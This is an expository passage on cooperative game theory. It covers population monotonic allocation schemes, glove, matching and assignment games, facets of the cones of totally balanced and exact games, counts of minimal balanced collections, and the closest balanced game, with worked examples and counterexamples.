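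We choose any core division x for the trio and pay each single player their own worth. For each pair ij, we split v(ij) so that i gets between v(i) and x(i), and j gets between v(j) and x(j). This is possible because v(i) + v(j) ≤ v(ij) ≤ x(i) + x(j).

In the game with values 0, 2 and 3, for instance, everyone receives 1 in every pair and in the trio. The proof also shows that every core division of a three-player game belongs to some scheme. With four players this can fail even when a scheme exists. *Assignment games with population monotonic allocation schemes* gives a game in which every coalition without player 1 earns nothing, and the others earn these amounts:

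| Coalition | 1 | 12 | 13 | 123 | 14 | 124 | 134 | 1234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Giving everything to player 1 in each coalition is a scheme. The division (1, 2, 2, 3) is in the core but does not belong to any scheme. It gives coalitions 13 and 14 exactly their worths, so players 1, 3 and 4 would have to receive 1, 2 and 3 in those pairs. They would then need at least 6 in coalition 134, which is worth only 5.

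**Theorem (Sprumont).** The four-player glove game has no population monotonic allocation scheme.

Players 1, 2 and 3 have two left gloves and one right glove. As in the earlier example with a single right glove, every core division gives player 3 the whole 1. Likewise, each of the four players owns the scarce glove in exactly one trio. Under a scheme, each would receive 1 in that trio and therefore at least 1 when all four play. The four players would need at least 4 in total, but they earn only 2.

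Every coalition in this game has a stable way to divide its worth, but no choice of one division per coalition keeps everyone's payoff from falling as coalitions grow. The game is also exact, so exactness does not guarantee a scheme. The three-player game with values 0, 2 and 3 has a scheme without being exact. The two properties are independent of each other:

| Game | Totally balanced | Exact | Has a scheme | Convex |
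|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four players with a total of 3/2 | no | no | no | no |
| Two-by-two market with gains 8, 5, 6 and 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| Three players with values 0, 2 and 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Four gloves | yes | yes | no | no |
| Modified glove game | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the modified glove game, a matching pair is worth 3, two gloves for the same hand 1, any trio 5 and all four players 10. The game is exact because it is the sum of twice the glove game and a convex game, both of which are exact. It also has a population monotonic allocation scheme. Each pair splits its worth equally, each trio gives 2 to the owner of the scarce glove and 1.5 to each of the others, and all four players get 2.5 each when they play together. The game is not convex, because the worths of {1,3} and {1,4} add up to 6, while those of {1,3,4} and {1} add up to 5.

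### Inequalities that compare coalitions

The glove game also violates a simple inequality from Norde and Reijnierse (2000), in *A Dual Description of the Class of Games with a Population Monotonic Allocation Scheme*. Every game with a scheme satisfies

v(ijk) + v(jkl) ≥ v(ij) + v(jk) + v(kl)

for any four players i, j, k and l. To prove it, split the payoffs in the two trios into three pairs. The payoffs of i and j in ijk total at least v(ij). The payoffs of k in ijk and j in jkl total at least v(jk), and those of k and l in jkl total at least v(kl). In the glove game, if i and k own left gloves and j and l own right gloves, the left side is 2 and the right side is 3.

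The inequality compares two work schedules. Each player's hours are the same in both, but the groups are larger in the schedule on the left. Balanced collections give the special case in which the larger group is always the full set of players. Norde and Reijnierse show that a game has a scheme exactly when it satisfies all inequalities of this more general kind.

With four players, a totally balanced game has a scheme exactly when it satisfies the inequality above and

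v(ijk) + v(ijkl) ≥ v(ij) + v(jk) + v(ikl)

for every way of naming the players. If the worths are whole numbers, some scheme then has only whole-number payoffs, which matters when the players share indivisible goods. This is no longer true with seven players. In Norde and Reijnierse's example, players 1 to 4 earn 2 together, and still 2 if any one of the other three joins them. Under any scheme, the newcomer therefore receives nothing. Any two of the first four earn 1 with the help of one of the other three, and the game forces their payoffs to be the same as in the larger coalitions. Each of the first four must then receive 1/2.

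### Matching and assignment games with a scheme

A single counterexample refutes a general implication but does not show how often it fails. For matching games, *Population Monotonicity in Matching Games* (Xiao and Fang, 2021) proves that the implication fails in all but very simple graphs.

A *double star* is a graph with two joined centres in which every edge touches at least one centre. Its centres are *dominant* if the edge between them is worth at least as much as any two other edges combined, one from each centre. If only one centre has other edges, the edge between the centres must be worth at least as much as each of them.

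**Theorem (Xiao and Fang).** Suppose every edge has a positive value. A matching game has a population monotonic allocation scheme exactly when each connected part of its graph, apart from isolated players, is a double star with dominant centres.

The triangle with edge values 3, 1 and 1 satisfies the condition, because 3 ≥ 1 + 1. The two players on the edge worth 3 receive 1.5 each whenever both are present. If only one of them is present with the third player, that one receives 1. The third player always receives nothing.

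The condition is necessary largely because of the inequality for two trios. Suppose edges join players 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, but not 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. Each trio in the inequality earns the value of its more valuable edge. These two values must add up to at least the total value of all three edges, which is possible only if both trios use the middle edge. The middle edge must therefore be worth at least as much as the two outer edges together.

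In a cycle of four players, two neighbouring edges can each play the part of the middle edge, so each would have to be worth more than the other. The same contradiction arises in a path of five players. Xiao and Fang rule out these induced subgraphs, whatever their positive edge values:

- a cycle of four or five players;
- a path of five players;
- the complete graph on four players;
- a *butterfly*, two triangles that share one player;
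- a *co-banner*, a triangle with a path of two more edges attached to one corner.

If two sellers can each gain from trading with either of two buyers, the four players form a cycle of four, so their assignment game has no population monotonic allocation scheme. Sprumont had already proved this, and his result covers the earlier market with gains 8, 5, 6 and 4. *Assignment games with population monotonic allocation schemes* shows that an assignment game has such a scheme exactly when its players split into separate markets, with no gains from trade between them, and each market has a single seller, a single buyer or a dominant central pair.

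Suppose seller 1 gains 5 with buyer 1 and 2 with buyer 2, while seller 2 gains 3 with buyer 1 and nothing with buyer 2. Seller 1 and buyer 1 form the central pair, and they are dominant because 5 ≥ 2 + 3. One scheme pays 2 to seller 1 whenever a buyer is present and 3 to buyer 1 whenever a seller is present. If the central pair gained only 4, the game would have no scheme, because the inequality for two trios, 4 + 4 ≥ 2 + 4 + 3, would fail.

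In an assignment game, either every core division belongs to some scheme or none does. Only some core divisions of the game in the table of worths above belong to a scheme, so that game is not an assignment game.

### Independent set games with a scheme

The two conditions that Wang and colleagues found for independent set games exclude some rows of projects in which each neighbouring pair shares a worker. A row of six projects meets both conditions, but a row of seven meets neither, because the middle project is three steps from each end and its two workers share no project with the workers at the ends.

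In the row of six, the projects are numbered in order, and worker 12 is the one shared by projects 1 and 2. Workers 12 and 56 can each complete a project alone, so the scheme always pays each of them 1. Worker 34 gets 1 whenever worker 23 or worker 45 is present, and workers 23 and 45 get nothing.

With seven projects, workers 34 and 45 can complete project 4 and earn 1. If worker 23 joins them, they can complete either project 3 or project 4, but not both, so they still earn 1. Worker 34 can earn this with either of the other two, so any core division for the three gives worker 34 the full 1 and the others nothing. Under a scheme, worker 45 would therefore also receive nothing in the pair with 34. But if worker 56 joins the pair instead, the same argument shows that worker 34 would receive nothing in the pair. The pair earns 1, which one of them must receive, so no such scheme exists. The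 game is still totally balanced because the graph is bipartite.

### Weaker forms of consistency

A relaxed definition lets a scheme distribute only part of each coalition's worth. Xiao and Fang cite a theorem by Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni that no constant approximation factor is possible for matching games.

A glove game gives a short proof of one version. Suppose k players each own a left glove and k each own a right glove, payoffs are never negative, and nobody's payoff falls when a coalition grows. We can treat players on the same side equally by averaging over all ways to exchange them. One right-glove owner and all k left-glove owners together earn 1, so each left-glove owner receives at most 1/k. Since payoffs don't fall as a coalition grows, a left-glove owner also receives at most 1/k in a single matching pair. The same bound holds for right-glove owners, so the pair can distribute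 at most 2/k of the 1 it earns, or 2% when each side has 100 players.

In *Population Lorenz-monotonic allocation schemes for TU-games*, Izquierdo Aznar, Montes and Rafels (2024) still distribute each coalition's full worth, but allow a member's payoff to fall when the coalition grows. They require only that the original members' new payoffs *Lorenz dominate* their old ones, which means that the lowest payoff must not fall, nor the sum of the two lowest, and so on. They prove that every game with such a scheme is still totally balanced.

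The four-player glove game has a scheme of this weaker kind. It gives everyone 1/2 when all four play, gives 1 to the owner of the scarce glove in each trio, and gives 1 to one member of each matching pair, no matter which. When player 4 joins players 1, 2 and 3, the original members' payoffs change from (0, 0, 1) to (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The lowest payoff rises from 0 to 1/2 and the sum of the two lowest rises from 0 to 1, although player 3's payoff falls from 1 to 1/2.

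## Inequalities that define the class, and what enumeration has shown

A game is totally balanced exactly when it satisfies a finite list of linear inequalities, one for each minimal balanced collection on each coalition. Some of these are redundant; for example, with four players there are 67 inequalities, excluding the trivial v(R) ≤ v(R), and 27 of them follow from the other 40. Kroupa and Studený determined, for any number of players, which inequalities are needed.

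### The cone of totally balanced games

A game with n players is a point in a space of 2^n − 1 dimensions, one for each non-empty coalition. Each linear inequality in the list is satisfied on one side of a flat boundary, and the totally balanced games form the region on the correct side of every boundary. This region is called a *polyhedral cone* because the inequalities have no constant terms, so any positive multiple of a totally balanced game is also totally balanced.

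A *facet* is a face of the cone with one dimension fewer than the cone. An inequality is *redundant* if the others imply it. Because the cone of totally balanced games has the same dimension as the space, one inequality per facet describes it completely, and none of these inequalities is redundant.

The partition of a trio into single players gives a redundant inequality. If

v(abc) ≥ v(a) + v(bc) and v(bc) ≥ v(b) + v(c),

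then adding the two and cancelling v(bc) gives v(abc) ≥ v(a) + v(b) + v(c). The other seven inequalities for three players are all necessary, because for each of them some game violates it and satisfies the rest:

| Inequality | Number of this type | A game that violates only this one |
|---|---|---|
| v(a) + v(b) ≤ v(ab) | 3 | ab is worth −1 and every other coalition 0 |
| v(a) + v(bc) ≤ v(abc) | 3 | a is worth 1, b and c are worth −1 each, and every other coalition 0 |
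| v(ab) + v(ac) + v(bc) ≤ 2v(abc) | 1 | the prize game |

The three-player cone can be pictured in three dimensions. Subtracting an additive game makes every single player worth 0, and rescaling then makes the trio worth 1, unless the original game was additive. The worths of the three pairs are then the coordinates of a point. The first six inequalities put each coordinate between 0 and 1, which gives a cube. The seventh requires the coordinates to total at most 2, which cuts off the corner where every pair is worth 1. That corner is the prize game, and the cut removes one sixth of the cube. The game with worths 0, 2 and 3 becomes the point (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), at the centre of the triangular face left by the cut.

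### Irreducible collections

Let B be a minimal balanced collection on a coalition M, with at least two members. B is *reducible* if two or more of its coalitions form a balanced collection on some coalition A smaller than M. Otherwise B is *irreducible*.

A partition into three or more parts is always reducible, because any two of its parts form a partition of their union. A less obvious example is the collection a, bd, cd, abc on four players, with weight 1/2 on each coalition. Its inequality is

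v(a) + v(bd) + v(cd) + v(abc) ≤ 2v(abcd).

The coalitions a and bd form a partition of abd, so v(a) + v(bd) ≤ v(abd). The coalitions abd, cd and abc, with weight 1/2 each, form another balanced collection, so v(abd) + v(cd) + v(abc) ≤ 2v(abcd). Adding these two inequalities gives the original one.

The same replacement works for every reducible collection. Suppose B has weights λ(S) and contains a collection C on A with weights μ(S). Let β be the smallest ratio λ(S)/μ(S) among the coalitions in C. The replacement lowers the weight of each coalition S in C by βμ(S) and gives A the weight β. For each player in A, the total weight of the coalitions containing that player falls by β and rises by β, so the new collection is still balanced on M. At least one coalition of C now has weight zero and is removed. The inequality for B is the inequality for the new collection plus β times the inequality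 for C.

A sum of this kind cannot define a facet. Any totally balanced game that satisfies it with equality must satisfy both parts with equality. Since the parts are not multiples of each other, such games form a face at least two dimensions smaller than the cone.

Kroupa and Studený define reducibility by the replacement itself, which is equivalent. One coalition in an irreducible collection may contain another. In one of their five-player examples, ab, acd, ace and abde have weight 1/4 each and bcde has weight 1/2. The coalition abde contains ab, but there is no smaller balanced collection among the five coalitions.

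### Why they match the facets

**Theorem (Kroupa and Studený).** The facets of the cone of totally balanced games correspond one-to-one with the irreducible minimal balanced collections on coalitions of at least two players.

The replacement argument shows that every facet comes from an irreducible collection. Conversely, suppose that B is an irreducible collection on M and that its inequality is a positive linear combination of the inequalities for some minimal balanced collections. We show that each of these collections equals B.

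First, none of them uses a player outside M. To see this, take a set R not contained in M, and consider the game in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains R and 0 otherwise. This game is totally balanced, and the inequality for B reduces to 0 ≤ 0, so every inequality in the sum must hold with equality. Applying this to R = N and then to progressively smaller sets R rules out every coalition not contained in M.

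Next, suppose that one of the collections contains a coalition that is not in B, and let A be a smallest such coalition. The term v(A) does not appear in the inequality for B, so it must cancel, which can only happen if A is the full player set of another collection in the sum. The members of that collection are smaller than A, so they all belong to B by the choice of A. But then B contains a balanced collection on A and is reducible, a contradiction.

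Every collection in the sum is therefore a subset of B. A collection on a coalition smaller than M would make B reducible, and a collection on M must equal B because B is minimal.

### Counting the collections

For three players, the irreducible collections on the full set are ab, ac, bc and the three partitions into a single player and a pair. For four players there are 18:

| Inequality | Number of this type |
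|---|---|
| v(ab) + v(cd) ≤ v(abcd) | 3 |
| v(a) + v(bcd) ≤ v(abcd) | 4 |
| v(ab) + v(acd) + v(bcd) ≤ 2v(abcd) | 6 |
| v(ab) + v(ac) + v(ad) + 2v(bcd) ≤ 3v(abcd) | 4 |
| v(abc) + v(abd) + v(acd) + v(bcd) ≤ 3v(abcd) | 1 |

The number of facets is the total number of irreducible collections over all coalitions. With four players, each of the six pairs has one irreducible collection, each of the four trios has four, and the full set has 18, so the cone has 6 + 16 + 18 = 40 facets.

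| Players | Minimal balanced collections on the full set | Irreducible ones | Inequalities for all coalitions | Facets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 41 | 18 | 67 | 40 |

There are 1,291 minimal balanced collections for five players, 200,213 for six and 132,422,035 for seven, not counting the trivial collection whose only member is the full set.

Bezalel Peleg published an algorithm in 1965 that builds the list for n players from the list for n − 1. For example, the collections for players a and b are the single coalition ab and the partition a, b. If a third player c joins one part of the partition, we get ac, b or a, bc. If c stays alone, we get a, b, c or ab, c. Combining the two old collections at half weight gives ab, a, b, and adding c to the single players then gives ab, ac, bc. Peleg listed the collections for up to four players, and a recent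 implementation listed them for up to seven.

No exact count is known beyond that, but Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026), in *On the closest balanced game*, prove that the number of minimal balanced collections on n players grows like

2^(n² − n + 1) / n!.

The formula comes from collections with exactly n coalitions. Writing the coalitions as columns gives an n × n matrix of zeros and ones, and there are 2^(n²) such matrices. Two matrices belong to the same group if replacing some coalitions with their complements turns one into the other, so each group has 2^n matrices. In almost every group, exactly two matrices describe minimal balanced collections, and each consists of the complements of the other's coalitions. This leaves about 2 × 2^(n² − n) matrices, which we divide by n! because the order of the columns doesn't matter. Collections with fewer than n coalitions make up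 a vanishing share of the total as n grows.

The formula is still inaccurate for the numbers of players where computers have completed the enumeration. For seven players it gives about 1.7 billion, 13 times the true number. It also counts reducible and irreducible collections together, so it does not give the number of facets of the totally balanced cone.

### Anti-duals and a conjecture about exact games

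If x is a core division of a game v, then −x is a core division of its anti-dual, the game in which each coalition S is worth v(N∖S) − v(N). The core condition for N∖S is x(N∖S) ≥ v(N∖S), so x(S) = v(N) − x(N∖S) ≤ v(N) − v(N∖S), and changing signs gives the anti-dual's core condition for S. Taking the anti-dual twice gives back the original game, so each core consists of exactly the negatives of the divisions in the other.

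A game is therefore balanced if and only if its anti-dual is. The same is true of exactness, because a core division that gives N∖S its worth in v becomes one that gives S its worth in the anti-dual. But the anti-dual of a totally balanced game may not be totally balanced. For example, take the three-player game in which each single player has worth 0, each pair 2 and the trio 3. Its anti-dual gives −1 to each single player and −3 to each pair and to the trio. Two players then earn a total of −2 separately but −3 together, so the subgame on any pair has an empty core.

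The anti-dual of an exact game is exact, so both games are totally balanced. Kroupa and Studený conjectured that the converse also holds.

They had good evidence. Applying an inequality to the anti-dual gives a mirror-image inequality for the original game, in which complements replace all the coalitions. For example, the mirror image of v(a) + v(b) ≤ v(ab) for three players is

v(bc) + v(ac) ≤ v(abc) + v(c).

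If the conjecture held in the form that Kroupa and Studený proposed, the facets of the cone of exact games would be the facets of the totally balanced cone that involve only coalitions smaller than N, together with their mirror images. This predicts 3 + 3 = 6 facets for three players. For four players, the six pairs and four trios give 6 + 16 = 22 facets, or 44 with their mirror images, and for five players the total is 2 × (10 + 40 + 90) = 280. The computed facets matched these predictions in both number and form. The five-player list came from Erik Quaeghebeur's calculations in probability theory, where exact games have another name.

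Studený, Kroupa and Kratochvíl (2018), in *On attempts to characterize facet-defining inequalities of the cone of exact games*, conjectured descriptions of both the exact and the totally balanced cones, neither of which was known at the time. The conjecture about totally balanced games was later proved and is the theorem above. Studený and Kratochvíl refuted the conjecture about exact games in 2022.

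### A counterexample with six players

We can see how the conjecture fails in a game with three couples, aA, bB and cC:

| Coalition | Worth |
|---|---|
| A single player or a couple | 0 |
| Two players from different couples | 2 |
| Abc, aBc or abC | 6 |
| Any other three players | 3 |
| Two couples | 4 |
| Any other four players | 6 |
| Five players | 8 |
| All six players | 12 |

The game is not exact, because no core division gives abc exactly its worth of 3. The coalitions Abc, aBc and abC together contain each of a, b and c twice and each of A, B and C once, so a core division x that gave abc exactly 3 would give these three coalitions a total of x(N) + x(abc) = 12 + 3 = 15. But each of them is worth 6, so a core division must give them at least 18 in total.

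The game is nevertheless totally balanced, because every coalition has a core division:

- A single player or a couple has 0 to divide, and each member gets 0.
- Two players from different couples, three players worth 3 and two couples can all pay 1 to each member.
- Three players worth 6 can pay 2 each, and so can all six players.
- Any other group of four contains one couple and at most one trio worth 6. If there is such a trio, its members get 2 each and the fourth player gets 0. If not, one member of the couple gets 0 and everyone else gets 2.
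- In a group of five, the player without a partner gets 4 and the others get 1 each. Any trio worth 6 inside the group includes the player without a partner, so it receives 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

The anti-dual is totally balanced because v is. If we add 4 per member to each coalition's worth in the anti-dual, we get v with small and capital letters exchanged. For instance, aBC is worth v(Abc) − 12 = −6 in the anti-dual, and adding 12 gives 6, which is v(Abc). Exchanging the letters or adding an additive game does not affect total balancedness.

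The conjecture is true for up to five players, so no smaller counterexample exists. The pattern in this one needs three couples. With only two, the corresponding coalitions Ab and aB divide the players into two groups, and their inequality, v(Ab) + v(aB) ≤ v(N), already holds in every totally balanced game. Complete enumeration for two to five players produced hundreds of inequalities that matched the conjecture, but they were weaker evidence than they seemed because these player sets are too small to contain the pattern.

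### Inequalities that do describe exact games

The failed inequality has a negative weight. Abc, aBc and abC have weight 1, and abc has weight −1. For each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player still add up to 1. The weighted worth is 6 + 6 + 6 − 3 = 15, which exceeds v(N) = 12.

Csóka, Herings and Kóczy had already used such weights in *Balancedness conditions for exact games* to characterise exact games with any number of players. They showed that a game is exact if and only if it is totally balanced and *overbalanced*. Overbalancedness adapts the condition for a non-empty core by requiring one of the weights to be zero or negative and giving the full player set no weight.

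Studený and Kratochvíl published the shortest list of inequalities for exact games in 2022 and present it in *Combinatorial description of facets of the cone of exact games* (2025). The list uses minimal collections that allow at most one negative weight, and keeps only the *indecomposable* ones. They put the complete list for up to six players online.

With three or more players, this list contains none of the ordinary inequalities for a non-empty core of the whole game. For example, every exact three-player game satisfies v(a) + v(b) ≤ v(ab) and v(ab) + v(bc) ≤ v(abc) + v(b). Adding these gives v(a) + v(bc) ≤ v(abc), which is therefore redundant for exact games, although it defines a facet for totally balanced ones.

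The list is also useful in statistics. Suppose we know only that the probabilities of some outcomes come from one of a set of distributions. The lowest probability of each event over that set then gives a *coherent lower probability*, which is an exact game with no negative worths and in which the grand coalition has worth 1. We can check directly whether a proposed table of lowest probabilities is coherent by testing it against the inequalities.

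### The geometry of balanced games

If only the whole game must have a nonempty core, the cone is larger and has one facet for every minimal balanced collection on N, reducible or not. A cone can also be described as the set of all sums of non-negative multiples of certain games. When the cone contains no complete line, the shortest such description uses its *extreme rays*, the directions that are not sums of other directions in the cone.

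The cones of balanced, totally balanced and exact games all contain complete lines, because if v is additive, both v and −v belong to each cone. Only additive games have this property, and fixing the worth of each single player at 0 removes the lines.

Garcia-Segador and colleagues (2025) found all the extreme rays of the cone of balanced games. These rays follow from the definition of the core. If x is a core division of v, then each coalition S smaller than N is worth x(S) minus a non-negative surplus, so a balanced game is an additive game minus non-negative amounts for individual coalitions. Conversely, lowering the worth of a coalition smaller than N never destroys a core division. The cone is therefore generated by the additive games and 2^n − 2 other rays, one for each non-empty coalition smaller than N. Each of the n additive directions counts as two rays, one each way, which gives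 2^n + 2n − 2 rays in total.

For seven players, the cone of balanced games can be described by 140 rays or by more than 132 million facets. The description by rays is so much shorter because a single core allocation proves that a game is balanced, while the inequalities have to rule out every possible objection.

Garcia-Segador and colleagues also study the balanced games in which no coalition has negative worth and the grand coalition is worth 1. These games form a polytope. Its corners are the games in which every coalition is worth 0 or 1 and some veto player belongs to every coalition worth 1. Any other game v in the polytope is an average of corners. If x is a core division of v, a random corner can be built by choosing player i with probability x(i), then making each coalition S that contains i worth 1 with probability v(S)/x(S) and every other coalition worth 0. The average worth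 of S is then x(S) × v(S)/x(S) = v(S). If x(S) is 0, the chosen player is never in S, so S is always worth 0, which equals v(S).

### The nearest game with a core

If a game has an empty core, one can look for the most similar game with a nonempty core. Garcia-Segador and colleagues (2026) keep v(N) fixed, since that is the amount the players have, and find the balanced game with the smallest sum of squared differences from v. A division in the core of this *closest balanced game* can then be proposed to the original players.

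The balanced game closest to the prize game lowers the worth of each pair from 1 to 2/3, and its only core division is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The totally balanced cover instead raises the worth of the trio from 1 to 3/2, which is more money than the players have.

Searching for the division x of v(N) is an easier way to find the closest game than checking every minimal balanced collection, since no complete list of these collections exists beyond seven players. For a given x, the best choice is to lower the worth of each coalition S with v(S) > x(S) to x(S) and leave the others unchanged. The problem is therefore to find the x that minimizes the sum of the squared shortfalls, v(S) − x(S), over those coalitions.

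The algorithm in the paper starts by treating every coalition as underpaid, which reduces the problem to a system of n linear equations. It solves the system to get a division, checks which coalitions that division underpays, and repeats the calculation with only those coalitions. When the set of underpaid coalitions stops changing, the division is optimal. In rare cases the algorithm cycles, and starting from a different set usually fixes this. With 20 players, it took about four rounds and 14 seconds on average. A standard method took almost three minutes with 12 players.

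The balanced game closest to a given game usually has a single-point core. In simulations with random worths, this happened for about two thirds of three-player games, 94% to 95% of four-player games and 99.9% of five-player games. The growth formula for minimal balanced collections helps to explain why. With n players, a game on a facet has a single-point core whenever the facet's collection has n coalitions, and almost all minimal balanced collections do when n is large. The paper proves a similar result for the smaller faces where facets meet. But a large share of the faces need not contain a large share of the closest games, so the paper's theorem about probabilities assumes that these games are not too concentrated on a few faces.

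This method ensures a nonempty core only for the whole game. The earlier four-player game with a total of 3/2 is already balanced, so the method leaves it unchanged, and the subgame on a, b and c still has an empty core. A similar search for the closest totally balanced game would need a separate division for every coalition.

### The missing list of extreme rays

Kroupa and Studený left open the problem of describing the totally balanced cone by its generators, and it still seems to be open. The work on balanced games does not settle it, because lowering the worth of one coalition can leave the subgame on that coalition with an empty core.

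For three players, the seven corners of the sliced cube give the answer. At each corner, the trio is worth 1, at most two pairs are worth 1, and every other coalition is worth 0. The game in which single players are worth 0, pairs 2 and the trio 3 is the sum of the three corners where exactly two pairs are worth 1. All seven corner games have a veto player, which agrees with Sprumont's theorem that every totally balanced three-player game has a population monotonic scheme.

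With four players, games with a veto player no longer generate all totally balanced games. The four-player glove game is totally balanced but has no population monotonic allocation scheme, so it is not a sum of monotone games that each have a veto player. If every single player is worth 0, all totally balanced games are monotone, so at least one extreme ray must come from a game without a veto player.

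For some related cones, there may be no convenient list of extreme rays. In *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games*, Grabisch and Tiwary (2026) study games that satisfy convexity or stronger conditions of the same type and can be described with a limited number of parameters. For some families of these games, an efficiently checkable description of the extreme rays would imply NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result does not cover totally balanced games.
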